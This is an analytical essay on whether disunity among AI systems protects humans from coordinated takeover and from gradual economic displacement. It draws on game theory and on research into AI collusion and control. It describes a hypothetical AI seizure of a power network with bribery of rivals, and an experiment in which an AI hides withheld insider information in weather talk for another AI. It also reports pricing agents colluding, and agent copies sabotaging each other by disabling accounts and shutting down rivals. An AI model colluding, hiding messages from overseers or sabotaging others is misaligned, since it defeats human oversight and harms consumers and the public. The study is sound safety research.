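# Why rivalry among AI systems does not protect humans from being outcompeted

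## Takeover by agreement and displacement by competition

Humans run the world's economies and governments and own nearly everything in them. Research on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) describes two ways humans could lose that position. In a coordinated takeover, one AI system, or several acting on a shared plan, seizes power. In uncoordinated displacement, many AI systems and the firms that use them compete with one another without a shared plan, and humans lose income, wealth and control because they are the weaker competitors.

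One common hope for safety is that AI systems with different goals will keep each other in check, so that no group of them can seize power. That hope concerns takeover, and whether rivalry would also protect humans from displacement is a separate, less studied question. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of human influence that needs no coordinated bid for power, and presents it as an alternative to the sudden loss of control assumed in most accounts of AI risk.

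In a hypothetical town with two haulage firms, one buys an AI system that plans routes and answers customers, and cuts its prices by a tenth. The other loses contracts for a few months, then buys a competing system from a different developer. At this stage, dispatchers who lose work lose it to people with better tools. Later, the remaining dispatchers add little to what the systems do, and both firms let them go. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models in practice, predicts that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI agents working alone.

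Management decisions then pass to the AI systems too. A system that plans routes has the data to decide which lorries to buy and which customers to drop, and a firm whose directors wait for the Monday meeting to approve these decisions falls behind one that lets the system make them. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure across the economy, perhaps to the point where firms that insist on strict human oversight can no longer compete. When the owner of the cannery retires, the best offer comes from an AI-run food company. The bank's lending system gives better terms to AI-run borrowers because they default less often. The town council, short of staff, hands its planning applications to another system. Humans have lost contracts, jobs, assets and decisions one at a time, without any agreement among the AI systems, and each haulier's system would still profit if the other firm went bankrupt.

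The same town could fall to a takeover instead. Suppose the systems that run the bank, the hauliers and the electricity network secretly agree to freeze every account and stop every delivery on a chosen night, until the council signs its powers over to them. This takeover has a plan, a group behind it and a moment of action, so an investigator could discover the plan, a member could betray it, and the residents would know the next morning what had happened. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines takeover in a similar way, as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so. He distinguishes this from cases in which the spread of AI merely makes the world too complex for humans to understand and shape.

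The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an official review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes a similar distinction between "active" and "passive" loss of control. In the active case, AI systems undermine human control. In the passive case, people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or trust them so much that they stop checking. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) repeats the distinction and lists competitive pressure among the causes of passive loss of control. Displacement overlaps with passive loss of control but can also happen without it. The town's residents could check every decision made by the AI systems they own and still lose the cannery to a higher bidder.

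How far displacement would go is in dispute. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual loss, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, contain only feedback that makes the loss worse. They depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas history suggests there would be conflict, reversals and abrupt changes of course. In the town, drivers might blockade the depot and voters might elect a council that bans AI-run firms from owning land. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and answer that firms that profit from automation can spend their gains on shaping politics and opinion. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between displacement and a plot, since displacement that people can interrupt is still not a plot. The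 evidence for large-scale displacement is thin in any case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the possibility that individual losses of autonomy accumulate into society-wide effects "highly speculative", and adds that researchers lack methods for measuring such effects.

### Coalitions and collusion

A multipolar world is one with many powerful AI systems or AI-backed actors, none of them dominant. Takeover and displacement are both possible in such a world. For a takeover, some of the systems would have to form a coalition and act on an agreement. In Bales's sketch, the members sign a binding contract to seize control and then use it to promote every member's goals. Even systems with modest goals might sign if seizing control were easy enough. He adds that this relies on strong assumptions about how powerful AI systems become and how well they coordinate.

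Collusion is a broader term, and it can occur without any bid for power. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, defines it as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. Economists call collusion explicit when the parties communicate and tacit when they do not. The survey gives the example of German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high. According to the survey, the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for AI systems, because their behaviour can become coordinated through a common origin, without any communication.

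If the town's two hauliers behaved like the German petrol stations, residents would overpay for deliveries, and the remedy would be more competition. Displacement instead harms residents through effective competition. Deliveries get cheaper every year and no systems collude, but the dispatchers still lose their jobs.

### Share, living standards and power

The claim that humans have lost their position could mean at least three things, so it is necessary to specify what they have lost. Humans can lose in one sense while gaining in another.

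The human share is the fraction of total income, wealth or decision-making that humans hold. For income it is

human share = income of humans ÷ (income of humans + income of AI systems),

where the income of AI systems is whatever AI-run firms earn and spend without any human being able to draw on it. This second quantity is close to zero today. About 60% of income in the United States pays for labour, as it has for over a century, but the rest goes to capital, and capital has human owners. A fall in the wage share is therefore not yet a fall in the human share. For the human share of income to drop, earnings have to escape human owners as well as human workers, for instance because firms reinvest them as the managing system decides, or because some AI systems come to own themselves in effect, a possibility that Kulveit and colleagues raise. They propose that statisticians track the AI share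 of national income as a category of its own, separate from labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount they spend unsupervised.

Living standards depend on what people can buy and how they live, regardless of what anyone else has. Suppose the town's residents start out receiving all of its income, $800 million a year, or $40,000 each. Twenty years later the town produces $8 billion a year. Residents receive $1.2 billion of it, and AI-run firms invest the rest in machines, computing and land. If prices haven't changed, residents can buy 50% more than before, with $60,000 each, but their share of income has fallen from 100% to 15%. In an ordinary recession in a town without AI, everyone becomes poorer while the human share stays at 100%.

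Power is the hardest of the three to measure. The residents might own every share in every local firm and collect the whole $8 billion, but still approve whatever the managing systems propose because nobody in town can judge the proposals. They would then have almost no influence over decisions.

Bales separates two meanings of "power". Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, above all to build a flourishing life. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. Power-over need not wrong anybody. A basketball coach, for example, decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. Bales calls illegitimate power-over "domination". He uses "incapacitation" for people losing the power to obtain food and shelter, form relationships and construct meaningful lives, and "disenfranchisement" for humanity losing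 its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

One party's gain in power guarantees another's loss only when the power gained is domination. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and energy help with almost any goal, which is a reason to expect them to seek power-to. It therefore doesn't show that humans will lose power as AI systems gain it. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains power-to, and so do the patients. An AI-run cannery that invents a better way to preserve food may likewise leave everyone in town more capable than before.

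So an argument from AI power to human loss needs a further step, and Bales offers two candidates. First, some resources are limited, so what one party acquires is unavailable to others. If the cannery buys the last flat land by the river, the builders cannot have it, though no one has forced them to do anything. Second, whoever uses power changes the world that others live in. Bales thinks severe losses are most likely if some AI systems have "broadly-scoped goals", which extend over long periods and large scales and so give a system reason to acquire resources without limit. In his footnotes, he allows that many systems with modest goals, each taking a little, could together deprive humans of what they need. The town example illustrates this case, which Bales leaves aside as too complex for his paper.

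In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) represent effective human agency at a given time as a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means no meaningful agency and 1 means strong human influence. They offer this as a rough guide rather than a calibrated scale, and acknowledge that a single number does not show how influence is distributed among people. A town where only the mayor can overrule the AI systems might score the same as one where residents can overrule them by vote.

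Their account is more useful for explaining what lowers the number. Delegation alone does not, because people keep their agency as long as they can, through suitable institutions, change the objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangement. A council that hands planning to an AI system keeps its power if it could take the work back within a month. Its legal right to do so is worth much less once the planners have retired and nobody remembers how to read a drainage survey. There is some early evidence of such loss of skill. In one clinical study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI support. People can still have power over things they don't run themselves, though. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares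 about without directly controlling AI systems. Most residents never managed the cannery, but they had some influence over it as customers, workers and voters.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic loss. In relative disempowerment, humans keep substantial wealth and purchasing power but gradually lose economic influence compared with AI systems. The economy grows, which may hide this loss. In absolute disempowerment, humans struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks rich. The town at $60,000 a head and 15% of income is a case of relative disempowerment.

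The label of disempowerment is harder to apply with confidence in more extreme cases. Suppose a people once held all the world's wealth and now hold 1% of it, but are ten times richer in the goods that factories and computers produce. Total wealth has then grown a thousandfold. By the definition these people are disempowered, but they may not have lost anything they should mind losing. That depends partly on goods whose supply cannot grow, such as land. If humans and AI systems together always devote the same fraction of their wealth to land, its price also rises a thousandfold, and a person who has ten times the wealth but started with no land can afford only a hundredth as much of it as before. Relative disempowerment can therefore become absolute, first for people who rent. Bales describes a similar case without the land problem, in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing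 society while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He counts this as disenfranchisement, but leaves somewhat open whether it is disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues describe several routes to absolute disempowerment. AI systems may outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, and firms may stop making things for human customers who account for too little of total spending. Kulveit and colleagues also include a condition in which humans can no longer take any meaningful part in economic decisions, and compare it to that of cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. This example does not fit the definition, which requires a failure to meet basic needs, because a resident with a warm flat, full cupboards and no say in anything still has those needs met. It is clearer to keep the word "absolute" for unmet needs,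 and to describe this resident as someone who has lost power but keeps a living standard for as long as the supplies continue.

Suppose AI systems remain too divided by their goals or their design to seize power together. Would their rivalry also keep competition from shrinking the human share of income, wealth and control, or would it make that share shrink faster? Could taxes, collective ownership or binding entitlements prevent the decline?

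## How disunity among AI systems is meant to protect humans

A disunity strategy is any safety plan that relies on AI systems being too divided, by their goals or design, to act together against humans. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that most people are decent and together can contain the occasional villain, so a world with many AI systems should be able to contain the few that go wrong. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* quotes this remark in support of a more detailed proposal. Altman doesn't explain in the remark why the other systems would resist those few instead of joining them.

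### Why collusion might fail

The engineer Eric Drexler has given the most developed explanation. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested superintelligent system. He answers, adapting his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*, that collusion tends to get harder as AI systems become more numerous and diverse and their roles more adversarial.

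Suppose a government asks an AI system for a plan to protect its power stations, but suspects the system would like to leave itself a way in. The government shows the plan to twenty other systems from different developers and rewards each of them for finding a flaw. The planning system can then deceive the government only if all twenty reviewers keep quiet.

Drexler argues that a conspiracy among AI systems is fragile when it needs many members and would fail if any of them refused to take part. It is more fragile still if the members have different histories and opposed objectives, can communicate only through a few channels, and lack shared knowledge of their situation. One-off decisions also make collusion harder, because the members can't build up trust or punish a traitor later. A few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly could collude much more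 easily.

Adding reviewers makes it more likely that at least one reports the flaw, but how much it helps depends on how different the reviewers are. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of reporting the flaw. A single reviewer then stays quiet 90% of the time. If twenty reviewers decide independently, the chance that all of them stay quiet is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But if the twenty are copies of one model and reason alike, either all of them report the flaw or none do, and the chance that none do is still about 90%.

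Drexler thinks developers would want most of these conditions anyway, since competing proposals and independent critics also improve the answers. He concludes that people could get trustworthy advice from a set of AI systems without being able to trust any one of them. Around 1990, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged him to publish the idea.

The argument is persuasive for question-answering systems that a careful developer has set up this way. It is weaker for the banks, hauliers and power companies of an AI-run economy. Their systems would communicate freely over the internet and do business with each other every day, and both make collusion easier.

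### Checks and balances

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on emerging technologies, applies the idea to society as a whole in its book *Gaming the Future*. The chapter *Welcome New Players* takes the United States Constitution as a model. The framers gave each official as little power as the job required and set institutions against each other, rather than trying to design a government whose goals would always be right. They accepted a slower government in return for a lower risk of tyranny.

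In the book's version for AI, many specialised systems trade voluntarily with each other and with humans. A system with only a small part in this economy depends on the others for most of what it wants, so it has an interest in upholding the rules. The book also borrows from computer security. In seL4, a small operating-system core, a program can reach another part of the machine only if it holds explicit permission, so an attacker who breaks into one program gains little. AI systems with equally narrow permissions would have less power to abuse. They wouldn't need good goals either, since according to the book, a system that craves resources is harmless if it can get them only through voluntary cooperation.

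*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the same institute, compares the dangers of a multipolar world with those of a world under one dominant AI project. Such a project could make its own values permanent, and would attract ruthless people eager to run it. An accident or attack in one place could be catastrophic. Rival states that expected the project to succeed might strike first. The essay acknowledges that a multipolar world has its own dangers, including the spread of advanced bioweapons, repeated takeover attempts, and multipolar traps, in which each party follows its own interest and all end up worse off. It concludes only that a multipolar world may be the lesser evil and deserves more study.

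In a draft paper, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein tentatively judge multipolar outcomes, in which many AI systems survive, to be safer than outcomes in which one system prevails. They imagine that each new superintelligent system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population survives, about 10% of its members will advocate for humans, and humans might also form coalitions with some of the rest, as small states do in international politics.

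This comparison assumes that the systems succeed or fail independently. If developers all use the same flawed training method, the population may contain no advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a different danger, that long wars between AI systems would make humans "civilian casualties", and they think multipolar outcomes are safer only if such wars are rare.

### The argument in four premises

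These defences share a line of reasoning, which can be stated as an argument about any AI system that tries to seize power:

1. At least one rival will notice the attempt in time.
2. That rival would lose if the attempt succeeded.
3. That rival has the power to stop it, alone or with allies.
4. The rivals will not strike a deal, with the aggressor or with each other, that leaves humans out.

Therefore the attempt fails, and humans keep their position.

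Suppose the AI system that runs the town's electricity network begins to lock out the human engineers so that it can cut off power to anyone who disobeys it. The AI system that runs the bank notices because the network has stopped responding to routine security checks. If the network's system could hide the lockout until it was complete, any warning from the bank's system would come too late.

The bank's system has a reason to object to the lockout, since its computers run on the same electricity and the network could soon charge it any price. A system with its own generators and no customers in town might have no such reason. The bank's system must also be able to do something about the lockout. For example, it might hold spare keys to the substations or be able to alert the engineers while some of them still have access.

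Then the network's system offers the bank's system permanent free electricity for the bank's computers in return for silence. If the bank's system accepts, the residents lose control of their electricity, even though a rival noticed the seizure, stood to lose from it and could have stopped it. The argument needs its last premise because of cases like this.

Whether a system can afford such a bribe depends partly on how many rivals need one. Suppose control of the network is worth $100 million to the system that seizes it, and the seizure would cost each rival able to intervene $5 million. The system could fully compensate nineteen rivals and still gain, but it would lose money if it had to compensate twenty-one. Each rival would also have to believe that the system will keep its promise once nobody can stop it.

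The power to stop a seizure depends heavily on timing. In the simplest of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's models, a leading system attacks as soon as it can and a second system prepares a defence. The leader wins if

attack time < lag time + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second system's development runs behind the leader's. If the leader needs 30 days to prepare its attack and the second system starts 15 days later but needs only 10 days to prepare, the defence is ready on day 25 and holds. With a lag of 60 days, the leader wins before the second system can do anything.

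*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, gives reasons to expect short lags between leading AI developers. The leading companies are close together, and training a successor model commonly takes three to six months, so a company a few months ahead has little time to make its lead decisive. Even a system that could defeat any single rival might lose to several at once. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which experienced players join forces against the largest empire when they see it will soon be unstoppable. He adds that much depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If defence is at least as easy, a population with enough well-behaved systems can contain a rogue one, as societies contain criminals. If attack is much easier, a single rogue might do immense damage or take over.

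### Would AI systems strike a deal without humans?

The usual objection is to the last premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligent AI to destroy humanity unless its developers work out how to align it, made this objection in reply to Drexler. If twenty systems far smarter than humans can all do better by cooperating than by fighting, they will probably find a way to cooperate, whatever humans have done to prevent it. They needn't share any values to do so, as long as their goals are not exact opposites.

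If two equally strong AI systems fought over a stock of resources and the war destroyed a fifth of it, each would have an even chance of winning the remaining 80%. Each can therefore expect 40% from fighting, compared with 50% from sharing equally. More generally, a system with probability *p* of winning a war that destroys a fraction *c* of the resources can expect *p*(1 − *c*) from fighting. They all do better by dividing the resources peacefully, with each getting its share *p*, whenever war would destroy anything. Millidge acknowledges in a footnote that AI systems might escape their rivalry this way, by agreeing to share the universe according to their relative power on Earth. Humans would get little from such an agreement if they had almost no chance of winning a war and nothing else to offer.

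The writer Peter McCluskey compares humans in this position to a kindergarten class that wants more cookies than the teachers allow. The children could in principle organise and negotiate, but teachers and school boards communicate far better than the children do and have long experience of how children behave. Competition between two schools wouldn't necessarily get either class more cookies.

The Foresight Institute takes part of this worry seriously. AI systems could let each other inspect their source code and prove how they will respond to an offer. This might let them make binding commitments that humans can't match, and so cooperate better with each other than humans can with anyone. They might also conceal their agreements. In an experiment by De Witt and colleagues that the book describes, an AI system had damaging inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal,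 but was allowed to discuss the weather. Asked for investment advice, it talked about clouds on the horizon. Human readers found this cryptic, but a second AI system recovered the hidden warning and based its advice on it.

Drexler answers that collusion among AI systems is not inevitable. Developers decide how many systems to use, what each one knows and how they communicate, so they can arrange things so that each system would expect to lose by joining a conspiracy. His claim holds if even one such arrangement works, because the opposing claim is that collusion wins under every arrangement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would add that any systems that share human values can insist on a place for humans in whatever deal the others make. Their model of attack and defence doesn't test this, because it assumes that AI systems cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

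Both answers are reasonable while people still control how AI systems are trained and connected. They are less reassuring about an economy in which firms choose their systems for profit and nobody designs the whole. A firm gains little from paying for extra critics or narrow channels of communication if the main benefit goes to society at large. So the last premise might fail in the world that competition produces by default, even if it would hold in one that people had carefully designed to satisfy it.

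### Experiments on collusion among AI agents

Researchers cannot yet observe superintelligent systems bargaining over the future, but they can study how existing AI agents set prices in a market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work by Fish and colleagues, in which agents built on language models set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The agents seemed to avoid price cuts partly because they expected rivals to retaliate. Small changes in the wording of their instructions also greatly affected prices.

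Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether AI agents still collude when they differ from one another. In their simulated market, each seller pays $1 per unit and an AI agent sets its price in every round. Most of the agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. They were told to maximise their own profit over time and could normally see their rivals' past prices, but did not know how demand responded to price. Each set-up had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row. With two sellers, the competitive price is about $1.47, and a monopolist would charge about $1.92.

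| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one that values only immediate profit | $1.62 | 10% |
| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | $1.58 | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, much as Drexler's argument would predict. Pairing a language model with a simpler algorithm that learns by trial and error also weakened it, keeping prices within 8% of the competitive level. A difference in model size barely affected the price, because the larger model took the lead and the smaller one followed.

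Adding sellers reduces overcharging less than the table suggests, because all the percentages use the competitive price for two sellers, and that price falls as sellers join the market. Under the same demand formula, it is about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Groups of three, four and five agents charged about 46%, 23% and 15% more than these prices. Three agents reached the full monopoly price for a market of three. Five never settled on a stable price, but their lowest price in the final round, averaged across runs, was still well above the competitive level.

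Keppo and colleagues also ran five trials per set-up with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model. Two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive price. Differences in patience reduced this markup to 36%, and differences in information reduced it to 42%, but these mixed pairs still colluded more successfully than matched pairs of the weaker model. Explicitly instructing two patient agents to avoid collusion lowered their price to about $1.04, close to cost. Firms that profit from high prices have little reason to add such an instruction, and regulators would find it hard to check whether they had.

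Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar market with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic attributes some failures of this kind to similarity among the agents. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model independently chose the same name for their branch of a software project.

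Agents from different developers can collude too, but their collusion doesn't always last. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email each other under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models began to coordinate prices once they learned they would be competing on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The models had no way to enforce the agreement, so the temptation to cheat undermined it, which is the effect disunity strategies rely on.

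Colluding on prices is much easier than sharing out power. Sellers can match a price without a contract, they discover cheating at once, and nobody has to make an irreversible concession. Another of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to a struggle for control. Each of three copies of the same model had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without being told about the others. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage each other, for example by disabling accounts and running scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts ended by force or never ended. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce.

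This is some evidence that more advanced systems will get better at settling conflicts with each other, as Yudkowsky assumes in his objection. But in many of the successful truces, the agents also cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. AI systems can therefore reach agreements that include humans, and whether they do may depend largely on their training.

The dispute over the last premise therefore remains open, but suppose the defenders of disunity are right. Developers keep their systems diverse, every attempt to seize power meets a rival that can stop it, and no coalition against humans lasts long. The town's residents never lose their electricity network to a plot, but the AI-run food company can still outbid every human buyer for the cannery. Drexler himself notes that many risks from AI are not safety risks and have no technical solution.

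## Why the protection does not cover competition without a plot

The sale of the town's cannery to the AI-run food company is a good test of the argument for disunity because nobody involved breaks a rule. The four premises describe a contest between an aggressor and its rivals, but this sale has no aggressor.

The protection relies on a rival noticing a plot in time, but a sale at a fair price involves no plot. Everyone in town can read about it in the newspaper and find no offence to report. A security check can reveal that a power network has locked out its engineers, but it would find nothing wrong with the sale. Any harm to residents comes from the combined effect of hundreds of such sales, and each buyer and seller deals with only one. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that it would also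 be hard to bring a legal case against automated firms that supply people with plenty of cheap goods, because competition policy judges firms by what they do for consumers.

The protection also depends on the rival losing if the attempt succeeds. This partly holds for the two haulage firms, since one lost contracts when the other automated. But the cheapest way to win them back was to buy a similar system. Once both firms have one, neither gains by returning to human dispatchers on its own, and the dispatchers bear the lasting loss. By contrast, if another system seizes the electricity network, the bank's system can't recover its position by copying the seizure.

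The rival also needs the power to stop the displacement. A competitor that wants to block the sale of the cannery can outbid the buyer, but if that competitor is another AI-run company, residents lose the cannery anyway. Competitors can undercut and outbid each other, but doing so speeds up displacement. The town council might be able to forbid the sale, but then residents are protected by a law rather than by rivalry among AI systems.

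Finally, the argument assumes that rival AI systems will not strike a deal that leaves humans out. This can be true and still protect nobody, because the systems can displace humans without a deal. People would benefit if every firm agreed to keep certain jobs or decisions in human hands, but the same divisions that stop AI systems from conspiring against humans may also stop them from keeping such an agreement.

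### What rivalry adds to the loss

The argument so far supports only the weak claim that disunity among AI systems doesn't prevent displacement. This claim requires that AI systems do the work better or more cheaply than humans, that owners and customers are free to choose them, and that no rule or agreement reserves anything for humans. All three conditions could also hold if a single AI company were dominant.

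A stronger claim is that rivalry causes part of the loss. Testing it requires comparing the town with a version that has the same technology but no rivalry. That version might not keep more human jobs, since a haulier with no competitors also saves money by dismissing its dispatchers. Rivalry makes a difference only where somebody would prefer to keep a human role but would lose business by doing so.

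Suppose each haulier employs a night supervisor who can overrule the routing system. The supervisor costs money and slows deliveries, but prevents some expensive mistakes. Each firm decides whether to keep or drop the role, and the table shows the resulting profits, with firm A's first.

| | B keeps the supervisor | B drops the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the supervisor | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
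| A drops the supervisor | 13, 4 | 7, 7 |

If B keeps its supervisor, A earns 13 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping it. If B drops its supervisor, A earns 7 by dropping its own and 4 by keeping it. Whatever B does, A earns 3 more by dropping its supervisor, and the same is true for B. So both drop their supervisors and earn 7 each, though each would have earned 10 if both had kept them. Neither firm has gained customers from the other, price cuts have passed the savings on to customers, and the expensive mistakes remain. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

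The firms lack an enforceable agreement. With a fine of more than 3 for dropping the supervisor, each firm would do better to keep the supervisor, whatever the other did. A promise alone would change nothing, since each firm would gain by breaking it.

Firms that compete year after year might keep their supervisors without a fine. Let *d* be the weight a firm gives to next year's profit relative to this year's, and suppose each firm threatens to drop its supervisor for good if the other does. Keeping the supervisor forever is worth 10/(1 − *d*). Dropping it first is worth 13 this year and 7 in every later year, for a total of 13 + 7*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the supervisor is at least as good if *d* is 0.5 or more. So two patient firms that can observe each other may both keep their supervisors.

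But this is tacit collusion, and disunity strategies are designed to make collusion fail. Differences in patience and information weakened cooperation between AI agents in the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, and they would weaken this cooperation too. An impatient firm would drop its supervisor at once, and a firm that couldn't tell whether its rival's supervisor still had real authority wouldn't know when to retaliate. A firm also retaliates by dismissing its own supervisor, so a breakdown leaves no human in either role.

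The conclusion from this example depends on the profits assumed. If both firms earned 11 after dropping the role, they would drop it even if they could make a binding agreement, and only the weak claim would hold. Also, some of the profit that the firms lose when both drop the role goes to customers as lower prices, so a competition regulator might see a pact to keep the supervisors as a cartel.

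The problem can arise even if each haulier's AI system serves its owner faithfully. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, model the design of AI agents as a strategic game and show that agents acting for their own stakeholders can settle into outcomes that are bad for the group. They propose mediation to change the incentives. In the town, the council could act as mediator by requiring a supervisor at every haulage firm.

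Governments can compete in the same way, and there is no council above them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states in this position compete to protect themselves, even if they have no desire to dominate. If a country required night supervisors everywhere, its haulage industry might move abroad. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to preserve human influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

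### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

Critch calls this kind of development a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it reaches the same end whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to rejoin them. It is agent-agnostic because the group still arrives even if different people lead at different times. It may be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by persuading that friend to leave.

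The hauliers are like the walkers in this respect. It makes little difference to the dispatchers which firm automates first, or whether one director has doubts. A director who refuses to buy the system will either give in later or lose contracts to firms that have it. Closing one AI company would also make little difference if another sold the same product.

Critch explains this robustness with a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course. A thermostat, for example, turns up the heating when an open window cools the room. Competitive pressure corrects slow or expensive production by taking business away from whoever is responsible. Critch tells several versions of a story in which this pressure always ends with automated firms using up resources humans need to survive. Firms automate management first in one version and engineering first in another. Automated rivals may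 replace the banks, or the banks may automate themselves.

Critch therefore suggests two kinds of intervention. One changes the agents, by giving every AI system strong preferences against marginalising humans. The other changes the process, by reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing more cooperative ways for firms to interact. In the two-firm game, the first would produce hauliers that refuse to drop the supervisor even at a loss of 3, and the second would add the fine. Critch considers both valuable and arguably necessary. If only one haulier refused to drop the supervisor, it would earn 4 while its rival earned 13, and it could eventually go out of business.

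Critch doesn't think all such processes are harmful. He endorses a proposal to have companies compete to supply AI regulation, because this competition could sustain itself in the same way while protecting society. He also cites policy research showing that competition sometimes raises safety standards and that its effects vary by industry.

One commenter admires the post but doubts its stories' assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. This is a fair criticism of any prediction about speed. Small hauliers with thin margins might have to adapt within a year, while a public hospital could keep its human staff for decades. The strength of the control loop depends on the penalty for ignoring it, which Critch doesn't estimate for any industry.

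### Six claims about losing influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues give a more systematic account, which covers culture and government as well as the economy. They use "alignment" for the degree to which a system, including a whole economy or state, satisfies what humans want. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments currently produce outcomes that broadly satisfy human preferences, but they don't do so automatically.
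2. People keep these systems aligned through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also stay aligned because they need human labour and thought to function.
3. If the systems need humans less, both forms of influence weaken and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively.
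5. The systems affect each other, so a loss of alignment in one can make another worse. For example, a company can use its wealth to influence regulation, and use the new rules to grow wealthier.
6. If many systems drift together, humans may become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually perhaps unable to sustain themselves.

None of these claims requires AI systems to share a goal or communicate. The third matters most for the town. A coffee drinker gets coffee because thousands of growers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and because the drinker has a wage to spend. If machines do all this work, and the drinker's job too, people lose the influence that their work and wages gave them over what the economy produces.

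Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually be replaced by those who don't. They give several reasons why resisting is expensive. A firm that wants fifty more experts must find people with years of training, while its competitor can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing. Employers must also pay human workers minimum wages and social contributions and follow safety rules, but they have few equivalent obligations when they use AI systems. People may also stop preparing for jobs before AI can do them. If students expect AI to take over accounting, fewer will train as accountants, and a firm that still wants human accountants will struggle to hire any.

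Social systems can check each other, much as rival AI systems are meant to. Governments regulate markets, and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that such checks will protect humans. First, one system can harm another through the same channels it uses to correct it, as when the tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape policy and culture. Second, relying on one system to correct another can overburden it. If the state supports everyone who loses a job, people become more dependent on the state when it has less need of them. Third, the incentives to replace humans apply within each system separately, so there may be no unaffected system left to correct the others.

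These reasons show that checks and balances could fail, but not how often they would. The tobacco example is also evidence that they can work, since many governments eventually restricted smoking despite the industry's money.

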